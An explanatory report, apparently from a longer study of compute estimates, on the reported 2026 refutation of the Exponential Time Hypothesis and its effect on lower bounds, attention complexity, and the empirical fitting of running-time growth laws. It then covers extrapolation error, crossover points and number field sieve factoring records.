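Each extra level of this recursion squares the number of groups, K, and reduces the work per shared bit by a factor of about √2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the work per bit falls in proportion to 1/√log K, which produces the square root in the running time. Formulas with very many clauses first have to be split into sparser ones, which adds the log log n.

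### Where the new algorithms begin to win

The improvement appears only when the number of variables is extremely large. If the constant hidden by the O were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent for a million variables would be about 0.97n, far worse than the old record of 0.386n. The new method would overtake the old one only at around 2^560 variables, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

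The real constants are worse. Majdoddin calculated the problem size above which the new algorithm beats the best earlier ones, then improved parts of Anthropic's method to lower this crossover point.

| Task | Crossover as published | After Majdoddin's improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Counting solutions, one clause per variable | 2^33,858 clauses | about 2^420 clauses |
| Counting solutions, 4.26 clauses per variable | 2^552,042 clauses | 2^10,766 clauses |
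| General 3-SAT | about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables | about 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables |

Writing down the last of these numbers in binary would take about a gigabyte. The figures leave out smaller terms in the running time, so the true crossover points are higher. OpenAI's main algorithm does no better. Stefan Szeider calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search for formulas with fewer than 2^(1.09 × 10^10) variables.

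Better engineering of the same idea would not make it practical. Majdoddin proves that, under his model of the running time, no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can save time on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. For the crossover to occur at a usable size, the savings would have to grow as a power of K rather than a power of log K, and no known construction achieves that. The refutation does not change the compute budget for any formula that a computer could store.

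### Results that rested on the hypotheses

The effect on theory was much larger. Hundreds of papers had proved that, if ETH is true, a particular problem can't be solved in less than a certain time. Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that around 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need re-examining (NDTV, *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*). Paturi was surprised by the refutation but said that research built around ETH would not disappear (The News, *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*).

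*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to agree with him. It builds on the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. Under SH, no algorithm solves SAT formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms save less than that, so SH remains plausible. The paper proves that many old lower bounds follow from SH with only a slight loss. If a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into another problem of size n = s^b, then SH rules out solving that problem in 2^(n^(1/b − ε)) steps. For 3-SAT formulas that can be drawn on a flat surface without crossing lines, b is 2. ETH implied that the exponent had to grow at least as fast as √n, while SH implies the slightly weaker bound that it can't be as low as n^(1/2 − ε).

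Other researchers now base their results on different assumptions. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* assumes that certain search problems, such as finding k mutually connected points in a network, stay hard even when the running time may grow arbitrarily fast with k and only its growth with the size of the network must be polynomial.

Some problems became easier in theory. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), the refutation gives subexponential algorithms for vertex cover, the problem of finding a small set of points that touches every link of a network. It isn't known to help when the chosen points must also be connected to each other, because describing that condition as a formula takes on the order of n log n variables, and the extra logarithm cancels the saving. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential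 Deterministic Time*, extends the saving to every computation that would take t steps if every guess were right, which an ordinary machine can carry out in 2^O(t log log t / √log t) steps.

A lower bound that has lost its supporting assumption may still be true, because most of the reductions work in only one direction. For example, the Orthogonal Vectors problem is to decide, given two lists of n vectors made of zeros and ones, whether some vector from the first list and some vector from the second never have a 1 in the same position. Comparing every pair takes about n² steps. A substantially faster algorithm would have refuted SETH, so SETH implied that the problem was hard. But a fast algorithm for k-SAT doesn't provide one for Orthogonal Vectors. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, notes that the problem's quadratic lower bound is still an open conjecture.

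| Claim | Position after October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0 (ETH) | false |
| k-SAT takes nearly 2^n steps for large k (SETH) | false |
| Deciding whether three of n integers sum to zero takes about n² steps | false |
| SAT takes more than 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for every ε > 0 (SH) | open |
| Orthogonal Vectors takes about n² steps | open, without its support from SETH |
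| Measuring how many edits separate two texts takes about n² steps | open, follows from the hardness of Orthogonal Vectors |
| NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm | open, unaffected |

The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues belongs with the last row. It relies on NP-hardness, not ETH, so the refutation neither weakens nor repairs it.

There is some independent evidence for the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture. Chukhin proves it for vectors of moderate length on circuits with a fixed number of layers, a restricted kind of computer that can still carry out exhaustive search. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) derives the conjecture from a new hypothesis about SAT formulas whose clauses get longer as the number of variables increases, a case that OpenAI's guarantee doesn't cover. But similar conjectures have been refuted in quick succession. Josh Alman and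 Virginia Vassilevska Williams solved the three-integer problem in about n^1.9992 steps, also in October 2026. For a billion integers this saves less than 2 percent of the steps, before counting the constant factor, so a conjecture can fail without making any practical difference to compute.

### Attention in neural networks

The most direct link between these hypotheses and the cost of AI is attention, the token-by-token comparison behind the quadratic law for standard transformers. For each token i, the network computes a query vector q_i, a key vector k_i and a value v_i. The output for token i is a weighted average of all the values:

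output_i = Σ_j e^(q_i · k_j) v_j / Σ_j e^(q_i · k_j)

Computing self-attention directly for n tokens takes n² comparisons of a query with a key. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) proves that if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true, this quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, even for computing a good approximation. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) derives further lower bounds from SETH through the Orthogonal Vectors problem and then the problem of finding the largest inner product between vectors from two sets.

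SETH can no longer support these results, but the later steps of the argument remain valid. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) starts directly from Orthogonal Vectors and shows that, if that problem is hard, attention takes nearly quadratic time whenever the vector length d grows with n, however slowly. The claim that exact attention needs quadratic time has lost one of its supports, but nobody has shown it to be false in this setting.

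Quadratic time is not necessary for vectors of fixed length d. Huang and Chen give an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as n^(2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1)), where ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down. That is almost linear for d = 2 or 3 and about n^1.33 for d = 4. Language models commonly use vectors of length 128, for which the exponent is 1.97. With a million tokens, the algorithm would save a factor of about 1.5, and factors that depend on d, which the formula omits, would probably more than cancel that saving.

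A much simpler way for developers to avoid the lower bound is to compute something else. The bound applies to computing the exact formula, or a close approximation of it, on the worst possible inputs, and a language model needs neither that accuracy nor good performance on those inputs. Duman Keles and colleagues also show that replacing the exponential with a polynomial makes linear time possible. When the entries of the query and key vectors are small enough, even ordinary attention can be closely approximated in almost linear time, at least for vectors whose length grows as log n. The nearly straight line in Epoch AI's timings of Claude Sonnet 5 is therefore compatible with all of these theorems. Anyone who forecasts quadratic growth for long texts is assuming that developers will keep using a particular formula.

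### Lower limits that need no hypothesis

Some lower bounds hold without any assumption. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that in November 2026 an internal Claude model proved a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture concerns the permanent, which is computed from a square table of numbers like the determinant, but with all the minus signs changed to plus. The determinant is easy to compute, but the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. No future algorithm that uses only these operations can avoid this growth, though the theorem doesn't apply to programs that use other operations, such as manipulating individual bits.

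The proven limits on computation in general are very weak. Chukhin points out that nobody has proved that any problem in NP needs circuits that grow faster than in proportion to the length of the input. As far as anyone has proved, a fixed number of components per bit of input might be enough for any of the planning and scheduling problems that people cite as obstacles to general AI.

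## Measuring runs and fitting a growth curve

Proofs establish so little about how much compute a real program needs that researchers usually run the program and time it instead, an approach called empirical algorithmics. It is often the only option for the best programs, because their many shortcuts make them too complicated to analyse mathematically. Timing a program is easy, but deriving a growth law from the timings that still holds at larger sizes is much harder.

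### Collecting the runs

The first choice is which instances to run. An instance is a single case of a problem, such as one SAT formula. Most studies use random generators because they supply as many instances as needed at every size, but random instances may be quite unlike those the program will be used on. Hoos (2009), in *A Bootstrap Approach to Analysing the Scaling of Empirical Run-time Data*, mentions generators modelled on real instances as a way to get instances that are both plentiful and realistic. He advises equal steps between sizes when the running time grows quickly, and allows geometric steps, such as repeated doubling, when it grows slowly.

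The next choice is between measuring processor time and counting operations. Processor time includes all the work the program does, but it depends on the machine and the state it is in. Pushak and Hoos (2020), in *Advanced Statistical Analysis of Empirical Performance Scaling*, saw running times shift by up to a factor of two for long periods, for instance when a processor changed its clock speed to avoid overheating. If the small instances run first and the large ones last, such a shift looks like growth with instance size. They therefore run instances in random order, a precaution they adopted after some puzzling early results.

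Operation counts avoid this problem, work for runs too short to time accurately, and suit an estimate in FLOP. But they leave out delays such as waiting for memory, and they approximate running time well only if each counted operation takes about equally long.

Instances of the same size can differ in running time by orders of magnitude. A few extreme runs then dominate the mean, so Hoos prefers the median. The median also doesn't depend on how long unfinished runs would have taken, as long as fewer than half the runs at a given size hit the time limit. In one of his experiments, Hoos stopped one run out of 100 after several weeks of computing, and the median was unaffected.

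A median doesn't show how slow the slower half of the instances are, and those instances matter most to a system with a real-time limit. The slowest run at each size is too erratic to fit a curve to. Hoos suggests using the 75th, 90th or 95th percentile instead, which requires running more instances.

### From timings to a curve

The quickest way to guess a growth law is the doubling test, which means doubling the problem size and dividing the new running time by the old one. If running time follows a power law, c × n^b, where n is the problem size, this ratio is 2^b at every size, so its base-2 logarithm is the growth exponent b.

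*Analysing the Empirical Time Complexity of High-performance Algorithms for SAT and TSP* (Mu, 2015) gives median running times for kcnfs, a program that solves 3-SAT. Going from 200 to 400 variables raised the time from 0.04 to 27.58 seconds, a ratio of about 690, which implies a power-law exponent of 9.4. Going from 250 to 500 raised it from 0.2 to 750.5 seconds, which implies an exponent of 11.9. Because the exponent rises, no single power law fits. But each extra 50 variables, from 200 up to 550, multiplied the time by between 4.7 and 5.8 with no clear trend, which is consistent with exponential growth.

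In *An empirical estimation for time and memory algorithm complexities*, Agenis-Nevers, Bokde and colleagues (2019) automate a similar procedure. Their software doubles the sample at each step, fits seven common growth laws and picks the one that best predicts measurements left out of the fit. They warn that it sometimes classifies n log n growth as linear.

Plotting the measurements can also help distinguish a power law from an exponential one. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and its slope is the growth exponent. An exponential law is a straight line when only the running-time axis is logarithmic. Over a limited range, however, the same data can look straight on both plots.

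Hoos found an example in the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through n cities. Concorde, long the leading exact solver, finds the best tour and proves that no shorter one exists. Its developers plotted its mean running times with a logarithmic time axis and concluded that the growth was exponential. Hoos replotted their data with both axes logarithmic, and the graph supported a power law just as well. He fitted both laws to sizes from 100 to 2,500 cities:

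- exponential: 60.3 × 1.00272^n seconds
- power law: 4.7 × 10^-16 × n^5.90 seconds

Both formulas give about 54,000 seconds for 2,500 cities. For 10,000 cities, the power law gives six years and the exponential gives 1.2 million years.

The fitting method also affects the result. Fitting a straight line to logarithms gives a 10 percent error the same weight at every size, while fitting the raw times gives the largest instances the most weight. Pushak and Hoos show the effect of weighting with BalancedZ, another SAT solver. A fit that weighted the sizes fairly evenly gave n^2.23 and underestimated the larger runs. Dropping the two smallest sizes gave n^2.79, which predicted the larger runs well. At a million variables, the two formulas differ by a factor of nearly 80.

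### Testing rival laws on larger instances

Hoos's method replaces judgement by eye with a prediction that can fail:

1. Time the program on many instances at each of several small sizes and take the medians.
2. Fit several rival laws to these medians.
3. Use each fitted law to predict the median at larger sizes.
4. Draw a new sample, with replacement, from the measured times at each small size. Refit the laws and predict again. After 1,000 repetitions, take the middle 95 percent of each law's predictions as its range. Statisticians call this resampling the bootstrap.
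5. Only then run the program at the larger sizes, and reject any law whose range misses the observed median.

He compared a polynomial (here a single power law, a × n^b), an exponential (a × b^n) and a root-exponential (a × b^√n). The root-exponential eventually outgrows every polynomial but grows more slowly than any exponential. Each law has two adjustable constants, so none has an advantage in flexibility.

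For Concorde, Hoos fitted the laws to instances of 500 to 1,500 cities placed at random on a plane, with 1,000 instances per size. The table gives the predicted ranges, in seconds, for larger instances.

| Law | Fitted formula | 2,000 cities | 2,500 cities | 3,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 8.8 × 10^-10 × n^3.78 | 2,298–3,160 | 4,988–7,871 | 9,430–16,616 |
| Root-exponential | 0.21 × 1.242^√n | 2,854–3,978 | 8,266–13,601 | 21,549–41,271 |
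| Exponential | 8.9 × 1.0031^n | 3,793–5,267 | 16,378–28,010 | 70,584–147,717 |
| Observed median | | 3,401 | 8,855 | 30,024 |

Only the root-exponential law passed at all three sizes. Its best single prediction for 3,000 cities, 29,958 seconds, was almost exactly right, but some of that accuracy must be luck because its prediction for 2,500 cities was 20 percent too high.

The ranges account for chance in which instances were sampled, but not for the possibility that the law itself is wrong. The polynomial's range for 3,000 cities ends at 16,616 seconds, but the true median was nearly twice that. A narrow range is therefore no evidence that a projection uses the right law.

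The extrapolation factor here was only 2, though that is extreme on Hoos's scale for fast-growing laws. Estimates for general intelligence usually involve far larger factors, and the error in those projections needs separate treatment.

### The Empirical Scaling Analyzer and its mistakes

Pushak, Mu and Hoos, in *Empirical Scaling Analyzer*, turned the method into a program that takes a file of sizes and times and produces a written assessment of each law. It also calculates a bootstrap range for the observed medians. Roughly, it reports that a law "fits very well" if the predicted range contains the observed range at more than 90 percent of the held-back sizes, and that it "tends to fit" if the two ranges only overlap at more than 90 percent of them. If a running time is unknown, the program counts it as zero for the lower end of the observed range and as infinite for the upper end.

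An example in their paper shows why it helps to hold back the larger sizes. EAX is a genetic algorithm that finds excellent tours without proving them optimal. A polynomial had about half the error of a root-exponential law on the sizes used for fitting, but the root-exponential law had the lower error on the held-back sizes.

Overlapping ranges are a lenient standard, because a very wide range overlaps almost anything. To measure how often the program accepts a wrong law, Pushak and colleagues generated artificial running times from a known polynomial, 2.58 × 10^-10 × n^3.37, with realistic random variation. They fitted the laws to sizes up to 2,000, tested them on sizes up to 4,500, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The table, which draws partly on their supplementary material, gives the share of trials in which the program accepted the root-exponential law.

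| Data used for fitting | Wrong law accepted |
|---|---|
| 16 sizes, 10 instances per size, 10 runs per instance | 96% |
| 16 sizes, 50 instances per size, 10 runs per instance | 74% |
| 16 sizes, 100 instances per size, 10 runs per instance | 51% |
| 3 sizes, 500 instances per size, 10 runs per instance | 6% |
| 16 sizes, 500 instances per size, 1 run per instance | 4% |

In 2009, Hoos recommended at least 50 to 100 instances per size, which now looks too few for data this variable. The table also shows that running new instances is a better use of computing time than repeating old ones.

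Many of the false acceptances are easy to spot because the predicted ranges are too wide to trust. With 10 instances per size, the top of the correct law's predicted range at size 4,500 was typically 247 times the bottom. Using only three sizes produces fewer mistakes, but they are harder to spot because the ranges stay narrow. Pushak and colleagues recommend about 11 sizes.

Testing on larger instances made the program much less likely to accept the wrong growth law. When the true law was exponential, the program accepted the root-exponential law 95 percent of the time if the only held-back size was 2,500, and 0.1 percent of the time if it was 4,500.

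The most worrying failure came from lower-order terms, parts of the running time that dominate at first but matter less and less as n grows. Pushak and colleagues generated times from

9.6 × 10^-7 × n² + 4.8 × 10^-17 × n^5

The second term overtakes the first at a size of about 2,700, beyond the largest size used for fitting. The program reported that a root-exponential law fitted very well, although the true law was a polynomial. It reported the same for a two-term polynomial, so the correct form wasn't ruled out, but a user would have had little reason to choose it. In a milder case, where the second term overtook the first at about 1,260, a single power law also "fitted very well", with an exponent between 4.00 and 4.74 instead of 5.

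Running larger instances corrects this kind of error. Someone estimating the compute for a general system can only run instances up to a certain size, so the error is a serious danger for such estimates.

### Travelling salesman solvers

Concorde spends part of its time finding the best tour and the rest proving that it is the best. Mu found that the time to find the best tour follows nearly the same root-exponential law as the total time, with a constant factor of 0.11 instead of 0.21. Proving optimality therefore roughly doubles the running time at every size but barely changes how it grows.

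In *On the empirical scaling of running time for finding optimal solutions*, Mu, Dubois-Lacoste and colleagues compared Concorde with EAX and LKH, two programs that search for good tours without proving them optimal. Both scaled significantly better than Concorde at finding optimal tours. The fitted law for EAX was 0.16 × 1.12^√n seconds for n cities. At 4,500 cities it gives about six minutes, while the formula for Concorde, which includes the time for the proof, gives five days. The times for LKH fell between a root-exponential law and a polynomial of about n^2.9.

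A program's settings can change the form of the law as well as its constants. EAX keeps a population of candidate tours and combines them to make better ones. When Mu increased the population size in proportion to the number of cities, a polynomial became the best fit. A measured law therefore describes one program with particular settings on one kind of instance, and a projection for the travelling salesman problem in general would need much more evidence.

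### Solvers for random 3-SAT

Large random 3-SAT formulas nearly always have a solution below about 4.27 clauses per variable and almost never have one above it. Formulas near this threshold have long been a standard test of difficulty. Mu and Hoos timed six solvers on them in *On the Empirical Time Complexity of Random 3-SAT at the Phase Transition*.

Three of the solvers, including kcnfs, are complete, meaning they search systematically until they find a solution or prove that there isn't one. The other three, including WalkSAT and BalancedZ, use local search. They start with a guess and keep changing the values of individual variables, so they can find a solution but can't prove that none exists. Mu and Hoos tested these three only on formulas that had solutions.

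The table gives Mu's predicted ranges and observed medians for two of the solvers at held-back sizes, in seconds.

| Solver | Variables | Polynomial | Exponential | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kcnfs | 450 | 98–122 | 120–161 | 156 |
| kcnfs | 500 | 328–439 | 562–889 | 751 |
| kcnfs | 550 | 972–1,402 | 2,622–4,902 | 3,896 |
| WalkSAT | 600 | 0.054–0.081 | 0.067–0.104 | 0.056 |
| WalkSAT | 1,000 | 0.23–0.56 | 1.15–4.20 | 0.385 |

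The running times of all three complete solvers grew exponentially with the number of variables, n. The formula for kcnfs was about 6 × 10^-5 × 1.033^n seconds. The running times of all three local search solvers grew polynomially, and the formula for WalkSAT was 8.8 × 10^-11 × n^3.19 seconds. At 1,000 variables, the kcnfs formula gives about 270 years, while WalkSAT typically found a solution in under half a second.

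The polynomial result has held up fairly well. It also described the 75th and 90th percentiles of the running times and was consistent with a few runs on formulas with up to 5,000 variables. Pushak and Hoos later found a small error in the code that generated the formulas, but correcting it and repeating the analysis did not change the result qualitatively.

The polynomial growth seen on 3-SAT doesn't carry over to 4-SAT, where each clause has four terms. On the corresponding random formulas, the running times of WalkSAT and probSAT, another local search solver, grew root-exponentially, and those of BalancedZ grew exponentially.

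Formulas from real applications can be much easier to solve than random ones. Pushak and Hoos ran lingeling, a complete solver, on formulas that engineers use to check hardware circuits for errors. They rejected the exponential law for all five circuits they studied in detail, and for three of them even the polynomial overestimated the running times on larger formulas. A curve fitted to a wider set of circuits, 5.15 × 10^-7 × n^1.44 seconds, gives about 8 seconds for 100,000 variables, whereas kcnfs took over an hour on random formulas with 550 variables. An estimate for a general system would thus depend enormously on which of these kinds of formula its everyday problems resemble, which can't be determined from SAT's worst-case complexity.

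### Why worst-case theory still stands

These results don't contradict the belief that SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, or bear on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That belief and the hypothesis both concern the hardest formulas of each size, and the median over random formulas can grow slowly even if a few formulas take exponentially long. Deciding SAT also requires recognising formulas with no solution, which local search algorithms such as WalkSAT can't do however long they run.

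Žnidarič (2005), in *A New Class of Hard 3-SAT Instances*, generated random formulas with exactly one solution and as few clauses as possible. Both complete and local search solvers took longer on these than on formulas near the 4.27 threshold. He reports exponential difficulty in a region that researchers had considered easy.

Theoretical expectations can also be too pessimistic for much easier problems. Pushak and Hoos timed the training of a support vector machine, a method for sorting data into categories, on images of handwritten digits. The documentation for the software they used gives the training time as quadratic in the number of examples, but the measured exponent was 1.51. With ten times as many examples, training would take about 32 times as long instead of 100. Pushak and Hoos suggest that the software may exploit some structure in the images.

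### What a finite set of runs can establish

An asymptotic law describes what happens as n grows without limit, but experiments only cover a finite range of n. Suppose an algorithm takes n² + 2^(n/1000) steps. At n = 10,000, the exponential term is about 0.001% of the total, so no realistic measurement would reveal it, and a quadratic curve would fit runs up to that size almost perfectly. But the algorithm's asymptotic growth is exponential, and at n = 40,000 the exponential term is already nearly 700 times larger than the n² term.

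Pushak and Hoos found a similar problem in practice with a set of SAT formulas. The solvers' running times grew slowly at first, then abruptly became worse than exponential. They traced this to an unnoticed change in the nature of the formulas as they got larger. They therefore advise using instances that differ in only one property affecting difficulty, which is easier with a generator than with real-world problems.

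*Using Finite Experiments to Study Asymptotic Performance* (McGeoch, Sanders and colleagues, 2002) accepts that experiments alone can't guarantee an asymptotic law. It recommends alternating between experiment and theory, as natural scientists do. Experiments suggest what to prove and can refute a hypothesis drawn from an incomplete proof. When a full proof isn't available, a well-tested hypothesis may have to take its place. The paper also gives five rules for inferring an upper or lower bound from data, and proves that they work for certain families of functions. These proofs have to assume that the true law belongs to the family, which the data can't establish.

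When theory does supply the form of the law, measured runs can support much longer projections. Quicksort's average running time is the sum of an n log n term and a linear term. Pushak and Hoos fitted the two constants to lists of up to about 3 million numbers, then predicted the time for 100 million, about 33 times as many. For three versions of the algorithm, the predictions were at most 19 percent too high.

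Their results for Timsort, Python's standard sorting method, show why it helps to know the form of the growth curve. On lists of up to 10 million numbers, a power law with an exponent of 1.19 predicted the held-back times slightly better than the law suggested by theory, which has n log n and linear terms. For 100 million numbers, the power law predicted 256 to 308 seconds and the theoretical law predicted 206 to 223. The observed median was 201 seconds, with a bootstrap range of 199 to 233, so the theoretical law was closer.

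## How error grows with distance from the measured runs

A projection can be wrong for two reasons. The fitted law can have the wrong form, as the power law fitted to Timsort did, or random variation in the timings can make the fitted constants slightly wrong. Statisticians have a formula for how much error random variation causes at any distance from the measured runs, but no formula based on those runs can limit the error from a law of the wrong form.

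### Statistical error

Suppose a program's running time follows a power law, so that its timings lie near a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Let x be log10 of the problem size and y be log10 of the time. After fitting a line to k measured sizes, one can calculate a 95 percent prediction interval, the range that should contain a new timing at x0 in 19 cases out of 20:

predicted y ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k + (x0 − x̄)² / S)

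Here s is the typical scatter of the timings around the line, x̄ is the average of the measured x values, and S is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The multiplier t comes from standard tables and allows for the error in estimating s from only a few points. The 1 under the square root accounts for the scatter of the new timing, and 1/k accounts for uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term accounts for uncertainty about the line's slope and is the only one that grows with distance from x̄.

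For five sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1,000 to 100,000, with a scatter of 0.05 in log10 (about 12 percent), x̄ is 4, S is 2.5 and t is 3.18. For a size of one billion, x0 is 9 and the square root is √(1 + 0.2 + 25/2.5), or 3.35. Multiplying t, the scatter and the square root gives 0.53 in log10, which is a factor of 3.4 either way.

| Projected size | Extrapolation factor | 95% range, either way |
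|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 1 | factor of 1.6 |
| 10^6 | 10 | factor of 1.8 |
| 10^7 | 100 | factor of 2.2 |
| 10^9 | 10,000 | factor of 3.4 |
| 10^12 | 10,000,000 | factor of 6.7 |

These errors are small for such long projections, and more data would shrink them. Timing each of the five sizes four times would reduce the error factor at one billion from 3.4 to about 1.6. If theory supplies the exponent and only the constant needs fitting, the factor is 1.4 at every distance. However, the interval, like Hoos's bootstrap ranges, is calculated on the assumption that the growth law is correct.

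### A term too small to see

Using a slightly wrong law may cause little error. In the invented memory example, one update takes 15 nanoseconds × n log2 n. Between 1,000 and 100,000 items, this looks almost exactly like a power law with an exponent of 1.11. Projecting that power law to a billion items gives about 700 seconds instead of 450.

A small hidden term can cause a much larger error. Suppose the program also stores every item in a lookup table with a fixed 20,000 slots, and compares each new item with those already in its slot. Storing n items takes about n²/40,000 comparisons. At one nanosecond each, these comparisons make up 1 percent of the update time at 100,000 items.

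| Items in memory | n log n term | Quadratic term | Quadratic share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25 milliseconds | 0.25 milliseconds | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 seconds | 0.025 seconds | 8% |
| 10,000,000 | 3.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 42% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 450 seconds | 25,000 seconds | 98% |

At a billion items, one update takes about seven hours, so meeting the 50-millisecond limit requires hardware 500,000 times faster. The estimate of 450 seconds implies hardware only 9,000 times faster. Allowing for an error of a factor of 3.4 in either direction gives a range of 130 to 1,500 seconds, which is still far below the true time.

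The designers would almost certainly have missed a 1 percent effect in timings that scatter by 12 percent. Averaging away the scatter would take hundreds of repeats at each size, and a small change in the processor's clock speed could still hide the effect. A single run with 10 million items would expose it, because the update would take six seconds instead of the three and a half predicted by the fitted law.

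### Changes in hardware and in the problems themselves

Even when the program's operation count follows the law exactly, the time per operation can change. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small memory that it can read in a few nanoseconds, while fetching data from main memory can take around 100 nanoseconds. If each item in the memory example occupies 16 bytes, 100,000 items take up 1.6 megabytes and fit in a typical cache, but a billion items take up 16 gigabytes, which is too much to fit. If every step had to wait 100 nanoseconds for data, the run would take 3,000 seconds instead of the projected 450. Data too large for main memory would have to come from disk, which is even slower.

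Larger jobs also need several machines, which have to exchange data. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, describe a calculation that repeatedly multiplied a matrix with 282 million rows by a vector. The matrix was too big for one machine's memory, so they spread it over eight. Each multiplication took 1.3 seconds, about 30 percent of it spent on communication. They note that adding machines shortens each step less than proportionally. Long jobs also run into more faults. Storage errors corrupted some of their files, but they recovered because they had saved intermediate results that they could check.

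None of these slowdowns would appear in a timed run that fits on one processor. Some level off, because a program that already fetches everything from main memory gets no slower per fetch until its data no longer fit there. A projection can allow for these slowdowns only if the designers know roughly what hardware the full system will use.

The problems may also change character as they grow, as happened with the SAT formulas whose solving time suddenly became worse than exponential. Suppose a planning program produces 3-SAT formulas with 3.5 clauses per variable for small plans, and the ratio rises to 4.3 for large ones. The small formulas would be easy to solve, but the large ones would be close to the 4.27 threshold, where formulas are difficult. Even with the same solver at every size, the early timings would be of very little use for predicting the later ones.

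### Crossover points

An estimate also has to use the algorithm that people would choose at the target size, which may not be the fastest one in the sample runs. If one algorithm takes c1 × n^b1 steps and another takes c2 × n^b2, where b2 is smaller but c2 is larger, the second becomes faster above

n = (c2 / c1)^(1 / (b1 − b2))

When the running times of two algorithms have close exponents, a small error in the constant factors greatly changes the input size at which one becomes faster than the other. The textbook way of multiplying two n × n matrices takes on the order of n³ steps, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes about n^2.81. If Strassen's constant factor were three times as large as the textbook method's, his method would become faster at about 300 rows. If it were six times as large, his method would become faster at about 11,000 rows.

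Some crossover points occur at input sizes too large to matter in practice. A sorting network is a fixed pattern of comparisons arranged in rounds, and many processors can carry out the comparisons in each round at once. Ken Batcher's network from the 1960s needs about (log2 n)²/2 rounds to sort n items. The AKS network, from 1983, needs c × log2 n rounds, which is fewer when n is large enough, but the constant c is huge. If c were 1,000, the AKS network would need fewer rounds only for lists of more than about 2^2000 items. Knuth concluded that Batcher's method is much better unless the list is too big to fit on all the computers on Earth combined.

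The computer scientists Richard Lipton and Ken Regan call such methods galactic algorithms. Hutter's fastest algorithm and the new 3-SAT algorithms are other examples. A few impractical methods become useful as hardware improves. Engineers had little use for low-density parity-check codes, a method of correcting transmission errors, when Robert Gallager devised them around 1960, but they are now standard in Wi-Fi. A better asymptotic bound should change a compute estimate only if the crossover point lies below the target size.

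### How the number field sieve works

Cryptography provides the best long-running test of this kind of projection. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number N that is the product of two primes. In 1991, RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge. Some of their names give the length in decimal digits and others in bits, so RSA-240, with 795 bits, is larger than RSA-768.

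The fastest published method for numbers of this size, the number field sieve, looks for two numbers u and v whose squares leave the same remainder on division by N, the number to be factored. For example, if N is 1,649, 41² leaves a remainder of 32 and 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80², so (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder. The product 41 × 43 itself leaves 114, so the difference 114 − 80 = 34 should share a factor with 1,649. The shared factor is 17, which gives 1,649 = 17 × 97.

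Remainders are easiest to combine into a square when they are smooth, meaning that all their prime factors are small. The number field sieve needs pairs of numbers that are both smooth, and these become rarer as N grows. Most of the work is in sieving, the stage that collects billions of these pairs. The program then builds a huge matrix from their prime factors and uses it to find a combination that makes a square.

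The standard formula for the cost, which cryptographers write as L[1/3, 1.923], is

cost = exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3) × (1 + o(1)))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The o(1) stands for a correction that shrinks towards zero as N grows without limit. Setting it to zero, the cost rises about 6,000-fold from 512 to 768 bits and about 1,200-fold from 768 to 1,024.

The formula isn't proved. It assumes that the numbers being tested are smooth as often as random numbers of the same size. *Refined Analysis of the Asymptotic Complexity of the Number Field Sieve* (Le Gluher, Spaenlehauer and Thomé, 2020) calls this assumption "very bold, and in fact wrong in several ways", although it is more accurate for very large N. Regulators still set the o(1) to zero, fix the constant from a record computation and extrapolate to decide how long RSA keys should be.

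### Predictions against the records

The comparison between RSA-240 and RSA-250 is the cleanest because the same team factored both, in November 2019 and February 2020, with the same software and similar settings. The formula predicts that RSA-250 should take 2.7 times as much computation as RSA-240. The team measured computation in core-years, each a year's work by one core of a particular Intel processor. For RSA-240, Boudot and colleagues used 76 core-years to choose a good mathematical set-up, 794 for sieving and 83 for the matrix, or about 950 in total. The French laboratory LORIA announced a total of roughly 2,700 for RSA-250, a ratio of 2.8. For sieving alone, LORIA gives 800 core-years for RSA-240 and 2,450 for RSA-250, a ratio of 3.1. Thomé (2024), in *Large-scale computational records for public-key cryptography*, puts the RSA-250 total at 2,900.

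| Step | Ratio from the formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits to 768 bits | 6,000 | "several thousand", an estimate |
| RSA-768 to RSA-240 | 2.2 | 0.7, with newer software and hardware |
| RSA-240 to RSA-250 | 2.7 | 2.8 in total, 3.1 for sieving |
| 768 bits to 1,024 bits | 1,200 | "about a thousand", an estimate |

The two estimates in the table, from *Factorization of a 768-Bit RSA Modulus*, are weak evidence because cryptographers commonly derive such ratios from the same formula.

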